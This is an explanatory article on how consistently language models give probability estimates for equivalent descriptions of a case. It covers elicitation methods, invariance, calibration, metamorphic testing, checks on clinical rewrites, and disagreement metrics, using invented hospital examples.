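# Consistency of language model probability estimates across equivalent descriptions of a case

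## What it means to give the same estimate for the same case

A language model can read a written account of the facts and estimate how likely an event is. Forecasters use such estimates to predict elections, and developers use them to grade the output of other models. The estimates vary with things that should not matter, such as the phrasing of the account or the order of its facts. A model can also give two different estimates when the same text is submitted twice.

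In an invented example, a hospital asks a model for the probability that a patient will have a heart attack within 30 days, and submits the case in three versions.

| Description of the patient | Estimate |
|---|---|
| A 62-year-old woman has had chest tightness for two hours. She has type 2 diabetes and does not smoke. Her first ECG is normal. | 12% |
| Woman, 62, type 2 diabetic, non-smoker. Two hours of chest tightness. First ECG normal. | 18% |
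| The first ECG is normal. The patient does not smoke and has type 2 diabetes. She is 62 and has had chest tightness for two hours. | 9% |

The three descriptions are equivalent because they give the same relevant information about one case, meaning one set of facts. If the hospital keeps every patient whose estimated risk is above 10%, it sends this woman home when the note begins with her ECG and keeps her otherwise. A study that records only decisions would count that difference, but it would not record the change from 12% to 18%, which raises the estimate by half without changing the decision.

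### Three ways to get a probability out of a model

The simplest way to get a probability estimate from a model is to ask for a number. The model writes "15%" and a program extracts it. This works with any model, including those available only through an interface, and the model can reason in text first. The number is generated text, so a second request can produce a different one. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) accordingly lists a printed probability as "a separate observable channel" from the probabilities that the model computes over words. Stated numbers can also hide variation. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025) compared human ratings with those of four Llama and Qwen models from 2024, and found that the models' ratings clustered at particular values while the human ratings were spread continuously. If a model answers in steps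 of five points, a rewording that would shift its estimate by two points may not change the number it states.

Another way is to read the probabilities inside the model. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A tester can ask whether the patient will have a heart attack, yes or no, and look up the probability of "Yes". If "Yes" has 0.12, "No" has 0.80 and all other tokens share the rest, the estimate is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.80), or 13%. This method involves no random sampling, so the same text gives very nearly the same figure every time, and any sizeable gap between two descriptions must come from the texts. However, it does not measure how much the answers that users receive vary from run to run.

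Much of this advantage disappears when the model reasons before it answers. In an experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), vision-language models answered a question, then reasoned further and answered again with all their earlier text still in the context. After one round of this, the probability of the answer tokens rose to nearly 1, although the models had not become more accurate. The probability of an answer token after a page of reasoning mostly reflects the conclusion of that reasoning, and another run may reach a different one. Limited access is also a problem. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* that most providers release only the few highest token probabilities.

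Token probabilities are also hard to interpret, because they measure how likely a piece of text is to come next, which may not match the model's estimate of the patient's risk. A model that puts the risk at 12% and answers sensibly should reply "No" nearly every time, so the probability of "Yes" could be close to zero. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* directly compares the probability that a model assigns to the words of a statement with the probability that the same model gives when asked whether the statement holds. The correlations were positive but weak, between 0.07 and 0.19 for Pearson and between 0.19 and 0.33 for Spearman, which compares only the order of the values. The probability of a whole sentence also falls with its length and shifts under paraphrase, so it is poorly suited to testing paraphrases. Single answer tokens such as "Yes" avoid the length problem.

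The third way is to ask for a yes-or-no answer many times and count the yeses. Twelve yeses in 100 runs give an estimate of 12%, with a standard error of about three points. Because the estimate is calculated from answers that vary between runs, testers have to repeat the whole batch to see how stable it is. Small wording effects take many runs to detect. With 100 runs for each description, a gap between 12% and 18% is little more than one standard error of the difference.

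It is also unclear what counting a model's repeated answers measures. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) distinguishes how often an answer occurs from the probability that an event holds. Huang and colleagues' pilot study shows how much the two can differ, because counting mostly recorded the model's most likely answer. They asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name one destination for a traveller leaving Indianapolis. At a low temperature (the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of tokens), the model named Chicago O'Hare all 300 times. At the highest temperature they tried, it named O'Hare 97% of the time and Chicago Midway otherwise. When they asked the same model to write out a probability for every airport, a single answer covered about 35 destinations, and the top five together held only around half of the total.

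*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples as different aspects of a model's confidence and measures them separately. A study that finds stable token probabilities has not shown that the probabilities the model states in its answers are also stable.

### Invariance, accuracy, calibration and coherence

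A model's estimates are invariant if they stay the same across equivalent descriptions of a case. If d₁ and d₂ describe the same case, invariance requires p(d₁) = p(d₂), where p(d) is the model's estimate for description d. Invariance alone does not make estimates useful, because a model that answers 50% to every question is perfectly invariant.

Accuracy is how close an estimate is to the outcome. The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A model that always answers 50% is invariant but scores 0.25 on every case. Accuracy does not guarantee invariance either. Suppose a model gives 90% for one description of an event and 97% for another, and the event occurs. Both Brier scores are low, 0.01 and 0.0009, but a rule that acts above 95% would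 treat the two descriptions differently.

Probability estimates are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated, and also invariant, meaning that equivalent descriptions of a case get the same estimate. But these forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. A model can also be calibrated without being invariant. Suppose that in one hospital, Dr Adams writes telegraphic notes and 10% of his patients have a heart attack, while Dr Brown writes full sentences and 30% of his patients do. A model that gives 10% to every telegraphic note and 30% to every other note is perfectly calibrated in that hospital. If Adams rewrites one of Brown's notes in his own style, the estimate drops by 20 percentage points even though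 the patient is the same.

Coherence is agreement between estimates for different but related events. For example, the probabilities that a patient will and will not return to hospital must add up to 100%. A model that gives 60% to both under every phrasing is invariant but incoherent. Another model might give 12% and 88% under one description of the patient and 18% and 82% under an equivalent one, so that each pair is coherent but the estimates still depend on the wording. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) groups the paraphrase rule, that equivalent questions get equal probabilities, with the negation rule in a list of ten consistency rules for forecasts. Grouping them is formally correct, since logically equivalent statements are equally probable, but it is useful to separate invariance from coherence because a model can do well on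 one and fail on the other.

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) measured this on seven current models. In one type of task, the models read what sources with known track records reported about a claim. Potash asked for the probability of the claim directly and, in separate calls, for the probabilities from which it can be calculated: that a source is careful, that the claim is true if the source is careful, and that the claim is true if the source is careless. The average of the last two, weighted by the probabilities that the source is careful or careless, should equal the direct answer. Potash then asked some of the questions in three wordings to see whether the gap between the direct and calculated answers persisted. Gaps are in log-odds, a scale that stretches out probabilities near 0% and 100%; near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

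GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, 0.26. GLM's gap mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, and the part that persisted across wordings was 0.11, with an interval that reached zero. Gemini's persistent gap was 0.28. Averaging over wordings would therefore remove much of GLM's incoherence but little of Gemini's. Claude Opus 5.5 had no detectable persistent gap, yet its gaps varied by about 0.34 between wordings, so a model can be coherent on average without being invariant. GPT-6.1 Sol, the most coherent of the seven, differed from its own recombined answers by only 0.08 but still differed from the true probabilities by 0.34.

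Accuracy can also improve while calibration gets worse. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, Joy (2026) had a small classification model called Laya sort user requests by intent, first directly and then by way of broad categories. On one dataset, using the categories raised the share of correct labels by 9.2 percentage points, but the typical gap between the model's confidence and its success rate grew from 0.046 to 0.124.

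The properties are separate but related. Within each of Potash's models, the questions with larger gaps also had larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Potash notes that part of this relationship is arithmetic, because when two routes to the same probability disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The same applies to equivalent descriptions. If two of them get estimates of 12% and 18%, at least one estimate is off by three points or more. If the estimates agree, both could still be wrong.

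### Why the estimate should stay the same

In probability theory, P(E | I) is the probability of an event E given information I. The expression has no term for the wording used to convey I, so if two descriptions convey the same information, there is only one probability to estimate.

In *Probability Theory*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes (2003) imagines a robot that reasons about uncertain propositions and sets three requirements for it. Its degrees of plausibility should be real numbers, they should move in the direction that common sense expects, and the robot should be consistent. Consistency includes the condition that the robot "always represents equivalent states of knowledge by equivalent plausibility assignments". Jaynes shows that only the rules of probability meet all three requirements. Someone who accepts different estimates for equivalent states of knowledge therefore gives up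 one of the premises from which he derives those rules.

Inconsistency can also be described in terms of bets. Suppose a model's estimates set the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the event occurs. If its estimate is 12% under one description and 18% under another, anyone can buy the ticket from it for 12 cents, sell it back for 18 and keep six cents whether or not the event occurs. Paleka and colleagues base their measure of inconsistency on guaranteed profits of this kind.

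People also give different estimates for the same case. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people judge an event more probable when its description lists its parts, such as "an infection, a bleed or another complication" instead of "a complication". Their theory describes these judgments but doesn't justify them. According to Sher and McKenzie's *Framing Effects*, Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1986 that any theory of rational choice must assume description invariance, a condition so basic that theorists usually leave it unstated.

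### Where the argument stops

The argument applies to descriptions that carry the same information, and logically equivalent sentences do not always do so. In Sher and McKenzie's example, a speaker can report a research team's record as a success rate or as the matching failure rate. Speakers tend to mention successes when the team has impressed them, so a listener who rates the team higher after hearing its success rate is responding to real information about the speaker's opinion. Sher and McKenzie call the two statements logically equivalent but not information equivalent. In a medical note, "denies smoking" and "does not smoke" differ in this way, because a doctor may choose "denies" out of doubt.

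Recent experiments support this reading. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave participants a report saying either that girls do as well as boys at maths or that boys do as well as girls. The group named second is the implied standard. Among participants in the first experiment who did not name these sentences as an influence on their judgment, 77% picked boys as naturally more skilled after the first version and 35% after the second. Across experiments with 1,593 people, those who were better at working out what such sentences imply were also more likely to endorse the implication. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015) goes further and rejects description invariance as a general norm of rational behaviour. Jaynes also recognised that ordinary language can imply things without stating them, but he left this out of his theory, in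 which an imagined robot takes every statement literally.

In the hospital of Adams and Brown, the style of a note was good evidence because it identified the doctor and so the kind of patient. Style stops being evidence once somebody rewrites the notes at random, but the model has no indication of this and may respond as if a doctor had chosen each word. A tester should therefore prefer changes that no reader would take as a hint. The requirement that the estimate stay the same under such changes is what software testers call a metamorphic relation, a rule for how the output should behave when the input changes in a known way. There is also a limit to how much variation wording can justify. A doctor's "denies" might justify a point or two of extra risk, but it is hard to think of anything a reader could infer from the three notes in the opening example that would double the risk from 9%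 to 18%.

The other limit is that Jaynes's condition applies to equivalent states of knowledge, and a reader may lack the knowledge or time to see that two texts are equivalent. A creatinine level of 2.0 mg/dL is the same as one of 177 µmol/L, but someone who does not know the conversion can give different estimates for the two notes without breaking any rule of probability. Likewise, a reader with one minute may notice a normal ECG in a four-line note but miss it on page three of a long one. This partly excuses the reader's inconsistency, but it does not make either estimate more correct, and it is a weak excuse for a model that easily converts the units when asked.

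### Resampling, rewording and reordering

Three different changes can produce a spread like the one in the opening example, and they call for different remedies.

Resampling means submitting exactly the same text again, and the resulting variation in estimates is resampling noise. Paleka and colleagues regard a little of it as harmless, since an election model is not worthless just because it gives a candidate 48% with one random seed and 50% with another.

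Rewording a case keeps its facts the same. The wording effect is the difference between the model's average estimates for two wordings, taken over many runs of each.

Reordering a description changes the sequence of its sentences but not their wording. Statisticians usually treat observations such as survey responses as exchangeable, and Madden (2025) explains in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* that this means the order of presentation should not affect the inference. In a patient's history, however, order can change the meaning. "She fell and felt dizzy" suggests a different cause from "she felt dizzy and fell", so a reordered note is equivalent only if no reader would take the order of the sentences for the order of events.

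Any comparison between two texts also includes resampling noise unless the tester removes it. Suppose the hospital submits its first note five more times and gets 10%, 17%, 11%, 19% and 13%. The 18% for the telegraphic note falls within that range, so the hospital can't yet tell whether the style mattered. Published figures can also mix the effects of wording and resampling. Potash collected one set of answers for each wording, so the paper's "rewording noise" includes any variation the models would have shown on identical text.

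## How equivalent descriptions are made and checked

A tester can check whether a model gives equivalent descriptions the same estimate, even when the true probability is unknown. Nobody knows the true probability that the woman with chest tightness will have a heart attack within 30 days, so the tester cannot mark an estimate of 12% as right or wrong, but an equivalent description should also get 12%. This check is a form of metamorphic testing, a software engineering method for testing programs whose correct output is hard to know.

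### Testing without the right answer

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, introduced the method with ordinary programs. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. A tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has a fault.

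Another example is a program that solves systems of linear equations. Swapping two equations should leave the solution unchanged, while swapping two columns of coefficients should swap the two matching values in the solution. Chen and colleagues show a faulty program that solves three equations correctly but reports no solution when the second and third equations are swapped. Substituting the first solution into the equations would not have revealed the fault, because that solution was correct.

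The rules in these examples are called metamorphic relations. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which Chen co-wrote, surveys 93 studies and describes the steps of a test. The tester picks an input, transforms it, runs the program on both versions and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation. For the hospital's patient, the relation is invariance, meaning that the model should give the same probability for both descriptions.

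Other relations require the output to change. If the tester replaces the woman's normal ECG with one that shows a typical sign of a heart attack, the estimate should rise. Sometimes the tester also knows how much the output should change. The probability of no heart attack should be 100% minus the probability of a heart attack, just as swapping two columns should swap two values in the solution. Tests that require a change are useful because they expose a model that gives the same estimate for every case.

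Whether a relation should require "no change" also depends on what the model outputs, because many transformations that work for testing labels change the meaning too much for testing probabilities. Zheng and colleagues give the example of replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent", which should not change a label of positive, neutral or negative. But the same replacement should raise the model's estimate of how likely the reviewer is to recommend the film.

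### Half a million tests and their false alarms

Metamorphic tests need no labelled answers, so testers can run them in large numbers. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for language tasks. They implemented 36 of these and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks included answering questions about a text and rating its sentiment. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their failure rates are a poor guide to those of models in late 2026.

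On average, the models violated the relation in 18% of tests, with 14% for GPT-4 and 21% for Hermes 2. The rate was 17% when the transformation was a paraphrase, 15% when it switched between active and passive voice, and 12% when it only added spaces. These are rates of changed answers or sentiment scores, not changed probabilities. In about 27% of all tests, the relation held even though the model's original answer was wrong.

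Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *LLMORPH*, describe a violation by GPT-4o. The model was given a sentence stating that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked to name geological features formed by glaciers using only that sentence. It answered "unknown". When the testing program inserted random spaces into the text, GPT-4o answered "cirque". The two answers conflict, so the test finds a fault without anyone having to decide which answer is right.

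When Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 violations from their large study by hand, they judged only 62% to be real faults in the model. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad transformation. For example, a program that imitates misspellings turned a question about the capital of Chile into one about its "apitpul". Other false alarms came from comparing answers. An automatic similarity score counted different ways of saying "unknown" as different answers, and "son" and "successor" as a conflict when the question was how Charles I and Charles II were related. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, considers the overall rate of false alarms comparable to that of metamorphic tests on older language software, and attributes it to the ambiguity of language.

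Probability estimates avoid the second problem, because a program can compare 12% with 18% directly. But they don't help with bad transformations, and neither does repeating the test. Cho and colleagues ran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs, and 38% failed in five or fewer, so some of the failures are resampling noise. But among the violations they had inspected, 46% of those caused by a bad transformation recurred in all ten runs, compared with 21% of those caused by real faults. A garbled question is garbled in every run, so a violation that recurs every time may still be a false alarm.

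### How one clinical study checked its rewrites

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, put much more work into checking the transformations. They took 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical datasets, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each question in ten ways, leaving the answer options unchanged. The model expanded abbreviations or introduced them, and translated clinical terms into everyday language or the reverse. It also reordered sentences, changed active verbs to passive ones, reframed the question, imitated another style of documentation, changed the format and cut redundant words. The researchers instructed it not to change negations, numbers, timing, severity, medication or the side of the body, and to leave the text alone if it could not make a change safely.

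| Step | Rewrites left |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini writes ten rewrites of each question | 2,000 |
| At least two of three entailment models accept the rewrite | 1,776 |
| Two model judges accept it | 1,753 |
| A clinician restores eight rewrites that the judges rejected | 1,761 |

The first check used entailment models, which are trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They were chosen because the more common method, which scores how similar two texts are, can give a high score to "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain".

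Each entailment model checked whether the original text entailed the rewrite and whether the rewrite entailed the original. If "She has diabetes and does not smoke" is rewritten as "She has diabetes", the rewrite follows from the original, so only the second check detects the missing fact. A rewrite that added a fact would fail the first check instead. A model accepted a rewrite if it assigned a probability of at least 0.85 to entailment in both directions and a low probability to contradiction. Two of the three models had to agree.

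Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, then judged whether each surviving rewrite had exactly the same clinical meaning as the original. A licensed clinician reviewed the same rewrites without seeing the models' decisions, then rechecked the 23 rewrites that the models had rejected. The clinician confirmed 15 rejections and restored the other eight rewrites.

The procedure is careful, but its checks are not fully independent. The authors set the 0.85 threshold by looking at how many rewrites the model judges accepted at different values, so the first check was partly tuned to the second. Only one clinician took part, so we can't tell how often two clinicians would have disagreed. The clinician reviewed only rewrites that had passed the entailment check, and nobody established how many of the 224 that failed it were good. If the check mostly removed the rewrites that changed the wording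 most, the remaining set understates how much wording varies in practice.

Reviewing every rewrite takes a lot of work, so other studies review samples. *Brittlebench* (2026) used a language model to judge 100 examples of each kind of change in each benchmark. For the kinds most likely to alter the meaning, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also labelled 35 examples each time. A sample can show that a kind of change usually preserves the meaning, but any faulty rewrites outside the sample remain in the data.

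### How often the models changed their answers

Alkaeed and colleagues gave the rewrites to 16 small open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Seven were general models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and nine had extra medical training. They did not let the models reason, and read the probabilities of the five option letters directly after the word "Answer:". They took the most probable letter as the model's answer, and its share of the five letters' total probability as the model's confidence. This method involves no random sampling, so differences between rewrites come from the wording.

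| | Range across models and datasets |
|---|---|
| Rewrites that changed the answer | 7% to 17% |
| Average shift in confidence | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Questions on which the model was right for some versions and wrong for others | 15% to 37% |

The last row is higher than the first because each question had about nine rewrites, and one changed answer is enough for the question to count. But the changes were concentrated on certain questions. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 7% of the DiagnosisQA rewrites. If those changes had been spread randomly across questions, nearly half of the questions would have had at least one changed answer, but the model switched between right and wrong on only 20% of them. That 20% excludes changes from one wrong answer to another, but the model got 80% of the original questions right, which limits how many such changes were possible.

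Reframing the question and translating clinical terms into everyday language were among the most disruptive changes. Using abbreviations or switching to passive verbs usually had less effect. Most models were less stable on MedQA, the harder dataset. Medical training made no consistent difference.

The shift in confidence compares the probability of the model's most probable option under each wording, even when that option changes. If a model gives 60% to pneumonia under one wording and 60% to heart failure under another, the shift is zero, although its estimate for pneumonia has fallen by at least 20 percentage points. The estimate for a particular diagnosis can therefore change by more than the reported 0.04 to 0.09. Confidence shifts were also only weakly related to changed answers, so a hospital can learn little from them about how stable the model's answers are.

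Some of the instability came from rounding the models' parameters to four bits, which the authors did to save memory. When they repeated the test on eight of the larger models at 16 bits, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 3% of the DiagnosisQA rewrites instead of 7%. The difference was smaller for most of the other models. The study does not show how large current models behave, especially when they reason before answering.

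### Changes in meaning that are easy to miss

A fluent rewrite can still describe a different case. The simplest error is a dropped negation, which turns "does not smoke" into "smokes". Other errors are harder to spot.

A rewritten description can lose a fact, and model judges are poor at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of clinical notes in which one note had a single error, and asked model judges to score each note against a transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's setup. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Rewording the judge's instructions did not solve the problem. Fox works for a company that evaluates AI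 systems.

A rewrite is easier to compare with its original than a note is with a conversation, because the two texts should match almost sentence by sentence. But Fox and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AbsenceBench, in which models given both the original and the edited document were still far worse at finding deletions than insertions. A model judge therefore adds little protection against omissions. The two-way entailment check is better suited to finding them, although entailment models are trained mostly on short pairs of sentences and may overlook one missing detail in a long patient history.

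**"Not mentioned" becomes "absent".** The hospital's notes on the woman with chest tightness do not mention breathlessness. If a rewriting model expands the notes into full sentences and adds "She is not short of breath", the new version contains a reassuring finding that nobody recorded. In *Unknown is not normal* (2026), systems that calculated clinical risk scores treated about one patient in twelve as less urgent than they should have when they counted undocumented findings as normal, even when the notes were clean.

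One protection is to allow three values for each fact. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (2026) instructs a model that extracts facts from discharge summaries to answer "yes", "no" or "not documented", and never to answer "no" just because the summary doesn't mention something. This scheme still records "patient denies alcohol use" as "no", which drops any doubt that "denies" conveyed.

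Paraphrasing can turn a possibility into a fact. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology report that lists chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) as one possible explanation for an enlarged space behind the breastbone. When the model Qwen3 8B paraphrased the report, it gave COPD as the cause. A reader of the paraphrase should give COPD a higher probability, so the two texts are not equivalent. People also make this mistake. Fox and colleagues found a clinician's own note that recorded "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

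Belem and colleagues measured how often rewriting a sentence changes how much certainty it expresses. They had five language models rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, then asked GPT-5.4-mini which version of each sentence expressed more certainty. They showed it each pair in both orders and did not tell it which sentence was the original. To check its judgments, they also had 129 people compare 240 pairs. The people often disagreed with one another, and GPT-5.4-mini's judgments were closer to their average than a typical participant's were.

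The models changed the expressed certainty in 24% to 38% of their paraphrases of radiology sentences and 38% to 64% of their paraphrases of scientific sentences. The rate reached 75% when they rewrote findings as newspaper reports. Most models raised certainty one and a half to two times as often as they lowered it, although Llama 3.3 70B more often lowered it in the radiology sentences. Larger models still changed the certainty of radiology sentences, Claude Opus 4.7 in 27% of paraphrases and GPT-5.4 in 19%.

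When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased radiology sentences repeatedly, it had raised the certainty in 20% of them after one round and in 40% after five. Descriptions made by paraphrasing earlier paraphrases would therefore drift further from the original case with each round, so it is safer to start each rewrite from the original.

Instructions to the rewriting model only partly prevented changes in certainty. When models writing scientific paraphrases were told to preserve the meaning, add nothing unsupported and keep the level of certainty, the share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40%. The changes also became about as likely to lower certainty as to raise it. This balance would remove much of the bias from an average over many rewrites, but 40% of individual pairs would still differ.

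These rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary medical notes, because half of the radiology sentences were selected for expressing uncertainty. When models rewrote or summarised whole reports, only 2% to 5% of the sentences that the authors could match changed in certainty, though they validated this measurement less thoroughly. They did not test how much such a change would move another model's probability estimate.

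### Could faulty rewrites explain the inconsistency?

If a rewrite changes the case, the model should change its estimate. A sceptic can therefore argue that studies of inconsistency mostly measure bad rewriting. This is a serious possibility when nobody checks the rewrites, since 38% of the hand-checked sample in Cho and colleagues' study were false alarms.

Undetected faults in the rewrites are a much less likely explanation for the changed answers that Alkaeed and colleagues recorded. A model that changes its answer for 10% of the 1,761 rewrites changes it about 176 times. The clinician found 15 faulty rewrites among those that had passed the entailment check. Undetected faults could explain all 176 changes only if the clinician had missed almost 12 faulty rewrites for every one found, and each missed fault had changed the model's answer.

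The differences between models also suggest that the rewrites rarely changed the correct answer. All the models received the same rewrites, but at 16-bit precision Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for 3% of the DiagnosisQA rewrites and BioMistral 7B for 13%. If 13% of the rewrites really required a different answer, Llama should have changed its answers at least as often, because it was far more accurate on the original questions.

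The sceptic's case is stronger for small shifts in probability. A slightly weaker hedge or a vaguer everyday word might justify a change of a few percentage points, though not a jump from 9% to 18%. An entailment model or a busy clinician would probably not reject a rewrite over such a small difference in meaning. Some of the average shift of 0.04 to 0.09 in confidence could therefore be a reasonable response to these differences. If two diagnoses are almost tied, such a shift could even change the answer.

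Another objection is that some of the apparent sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 versions of the instructions on each benchmark. With the usual automatic scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on one benchmark ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions. When a language model judged the answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The paper concludes that much of the reported sensitivity comes from scoring methods that mark correct answers wrong because of their form.

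The clinical study by Alkaeed and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer options, which is one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. Some of the 16 models might have been more stable if they had written out their answers. But Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and not the facts of a case, and average accuracy can be stable even when individual answers are not. Even when people scored a sample of the answers, the model was consistently right or consistently wrong across all 12 versions of the instructions for only 73% of the questions.

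Filtering removes many faulty rewrites, but it cannot prove that the remaining ones are equivalent, because a check can miss a difference between two texts and several models can easily miss the same omission. Equivalence also depends on the question. Leaving out the woman's occupation may not matter for her risk of a heart attack, but it could matter for the probability that she returns to work within a month.

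Testers can reduce the problem when they create the descriptions. A program that converts units or expands a fixed list of abbreviations makes fewer unexpected changes than a language model. Testers can also write down the facts first, marking each finding as present, absent or not documented, and then check every description against the list. Fox and colleagues found that asking about one fact at a time helped model judges detect omissions, but their better method flagged only 37% of the notes with a missing fact, along with 6% of the complete ones. For medical cases, testers can also check whether the change in wording affects physicians' own judgments.

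It also matters which model writes the descriptions. In the study by Cho and colleagues, Hermes 2 produced many of the transformations and was also one of the models tested. In a small exploratory comparison in *Unknown is not normal*, a Claude model extracting facts from notes seemed to do about three percentage points better when another Claude model had written the notes. Text from a model's own family may be easier for it to read, so descriptions from several sources give a fairer test.

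Finally, testers can measure how many errors their checks miss by planting some. They could delete the ECG result from 50 rewrites, change "possible" to "definite" in another 50, and run all 100 through the same checks as the rest. If 40 of the 50 rewrites without an ECG result pass, the checks do not reliably find omissions, and the tester should expect similar omissions in the descriptions that were supposed to be equivalent.

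## How disagreement between estimates is measured

To measure disagreement, a tester submits equivalent descriptions to a model and compares its estimates. The model gave estimates of 12%, 18% and 9% for the hospital's three notes on the woman with chest tightness. This disagreement can look small or large depending on the measure, and most measures don't separate the effect of wording from the random variation between repeated runs of the same description.

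### Differences, flips and worst cases

The mean absolute difference is the average gap between two estimates, ignoring its direction. The gaps between the three notes are 6, 3 and 9 percentage points, so the mean is 6. This number is easy to understand, but it doesn't show whether the differences run in the same direction. It is five points if telegraphic notes raise every patient's estimate by five points, and also if they raise half of the estimates by five points and lower the other half by five. The hospital could correct the first problem by subtracting five points, but not the second, so testers should also report the average signed difference. The measure also treats a move from 1% to 7% like one from 47% to 53%, although the first makes the risk seven times as high.

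A difference in log-odds gives the same percentage-point gap more weight when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). The gap between 12% and 18% is 0.48, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. As Potash notes, a move from 1% to 2% counts as much on this scale as one from 33% to 50%. This is useful for rare events, but it can make trivial gaps look serious. Going from 0.1% to 0.3% is a difference of 1.1, more than twice the gap between 12% and 18%, yet it would not change what the hospital does.

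The flip rate is the share of descriptions for which the decision changes. With the hospital's 10% threshold, the woman is sent home only if the estimate is 9%. One of the two rewordings changes the decision reached from the first note, so the flip rate is 50%. If every pair of descriptions is compared instead, two of the three pairs disagree and the rate is 67%, so a published flip rate means little without the counting method. The rate also depends on where the estimates lie relative to the threshold, since a shift from 10.1% to 9.9% counts as a flip and a much larger shift from 40% to 70% does not.

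*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that individual answers can change often across paraphrases while overall accuracy stays fairly stable. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) measure the probability that a model is right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. Suppose a model answers 80% of all paraphrases correctly. This probability is 100% if the model gets either all or none of the paraphrases of each problem right, but only 68% if it gets 80% of the paraphrases of each problem right, because 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs then contain one right answer and one wrong one.

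The range is the gap between the highest and lowest estimates, which is nine points for the three notes. The worst case is the largest range for any case. These measures matter when a single bad estimate can do harm. However, the range grows with the number of descriptions even if the model is no less consistent. When estimates follow a bell curve, the average range of ten estimates is about 2.7 times that of two. *Brittlebench* reports the largest drop in accuracy within each group of changes, but it includes six kinds of word-level change and three kinds of added context, so the word-level group has more chances to produce a large drop.

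### Why a high correlation is not enough

In another invented example, the hospital gets estimates for five patients from notes in full sentences and from telegraphic notes.

| Patient | Full sentences | Telegraphic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 10% | 20% |
| 3 | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% |
| 5 | 60% | 70% |

The correlation between the columns is exactly 1, because a constant shift doesn't affect correlation. But every estimate differs by ten points between the columns, so whether the first two patients go home depends on the style of their notes.

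Studies of language models often report stability as a correlation. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) asked GPT models to rate metaphors in two separate sessions and measured reliability by the correlations between sessions. These were all above 0.90 through the programming interface, but they could be that high even if every rating rose in the second session. *AlienBench* (2026) scores models on the alien creatures they invent. It compares scores under different wordings of its instructions by rank correlation, which shows whether the models keep their order, and by mean absolute difference, which shows how far their scores move.

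The intraclass correlation, a stricter alternative, is the share of the variation in estimates that comes from real differences between cases. It has several versions, including consistency, which ignores a constant shift between sets of estimates, and absolute agreement, which counts the shift as disagreement. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a higher value for consistency indicates a systematic shift. For the five patients, the values are 1.00 for consistency and 0.91 for absolute agreement. Qin, Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients*, found no consensus on which version to use for repeated measurements, so a study should name the one it chose.

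Even 0.91 overstates how closely the estimates agree. Under a common guideline by Koo and Li, which *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* applies, values above 0.9 are excellent and those between 0.5 and 0.75 are moderate. The value for the five patients counts as excellent because their risks differ so much that a shift of ten points is small in comparison.

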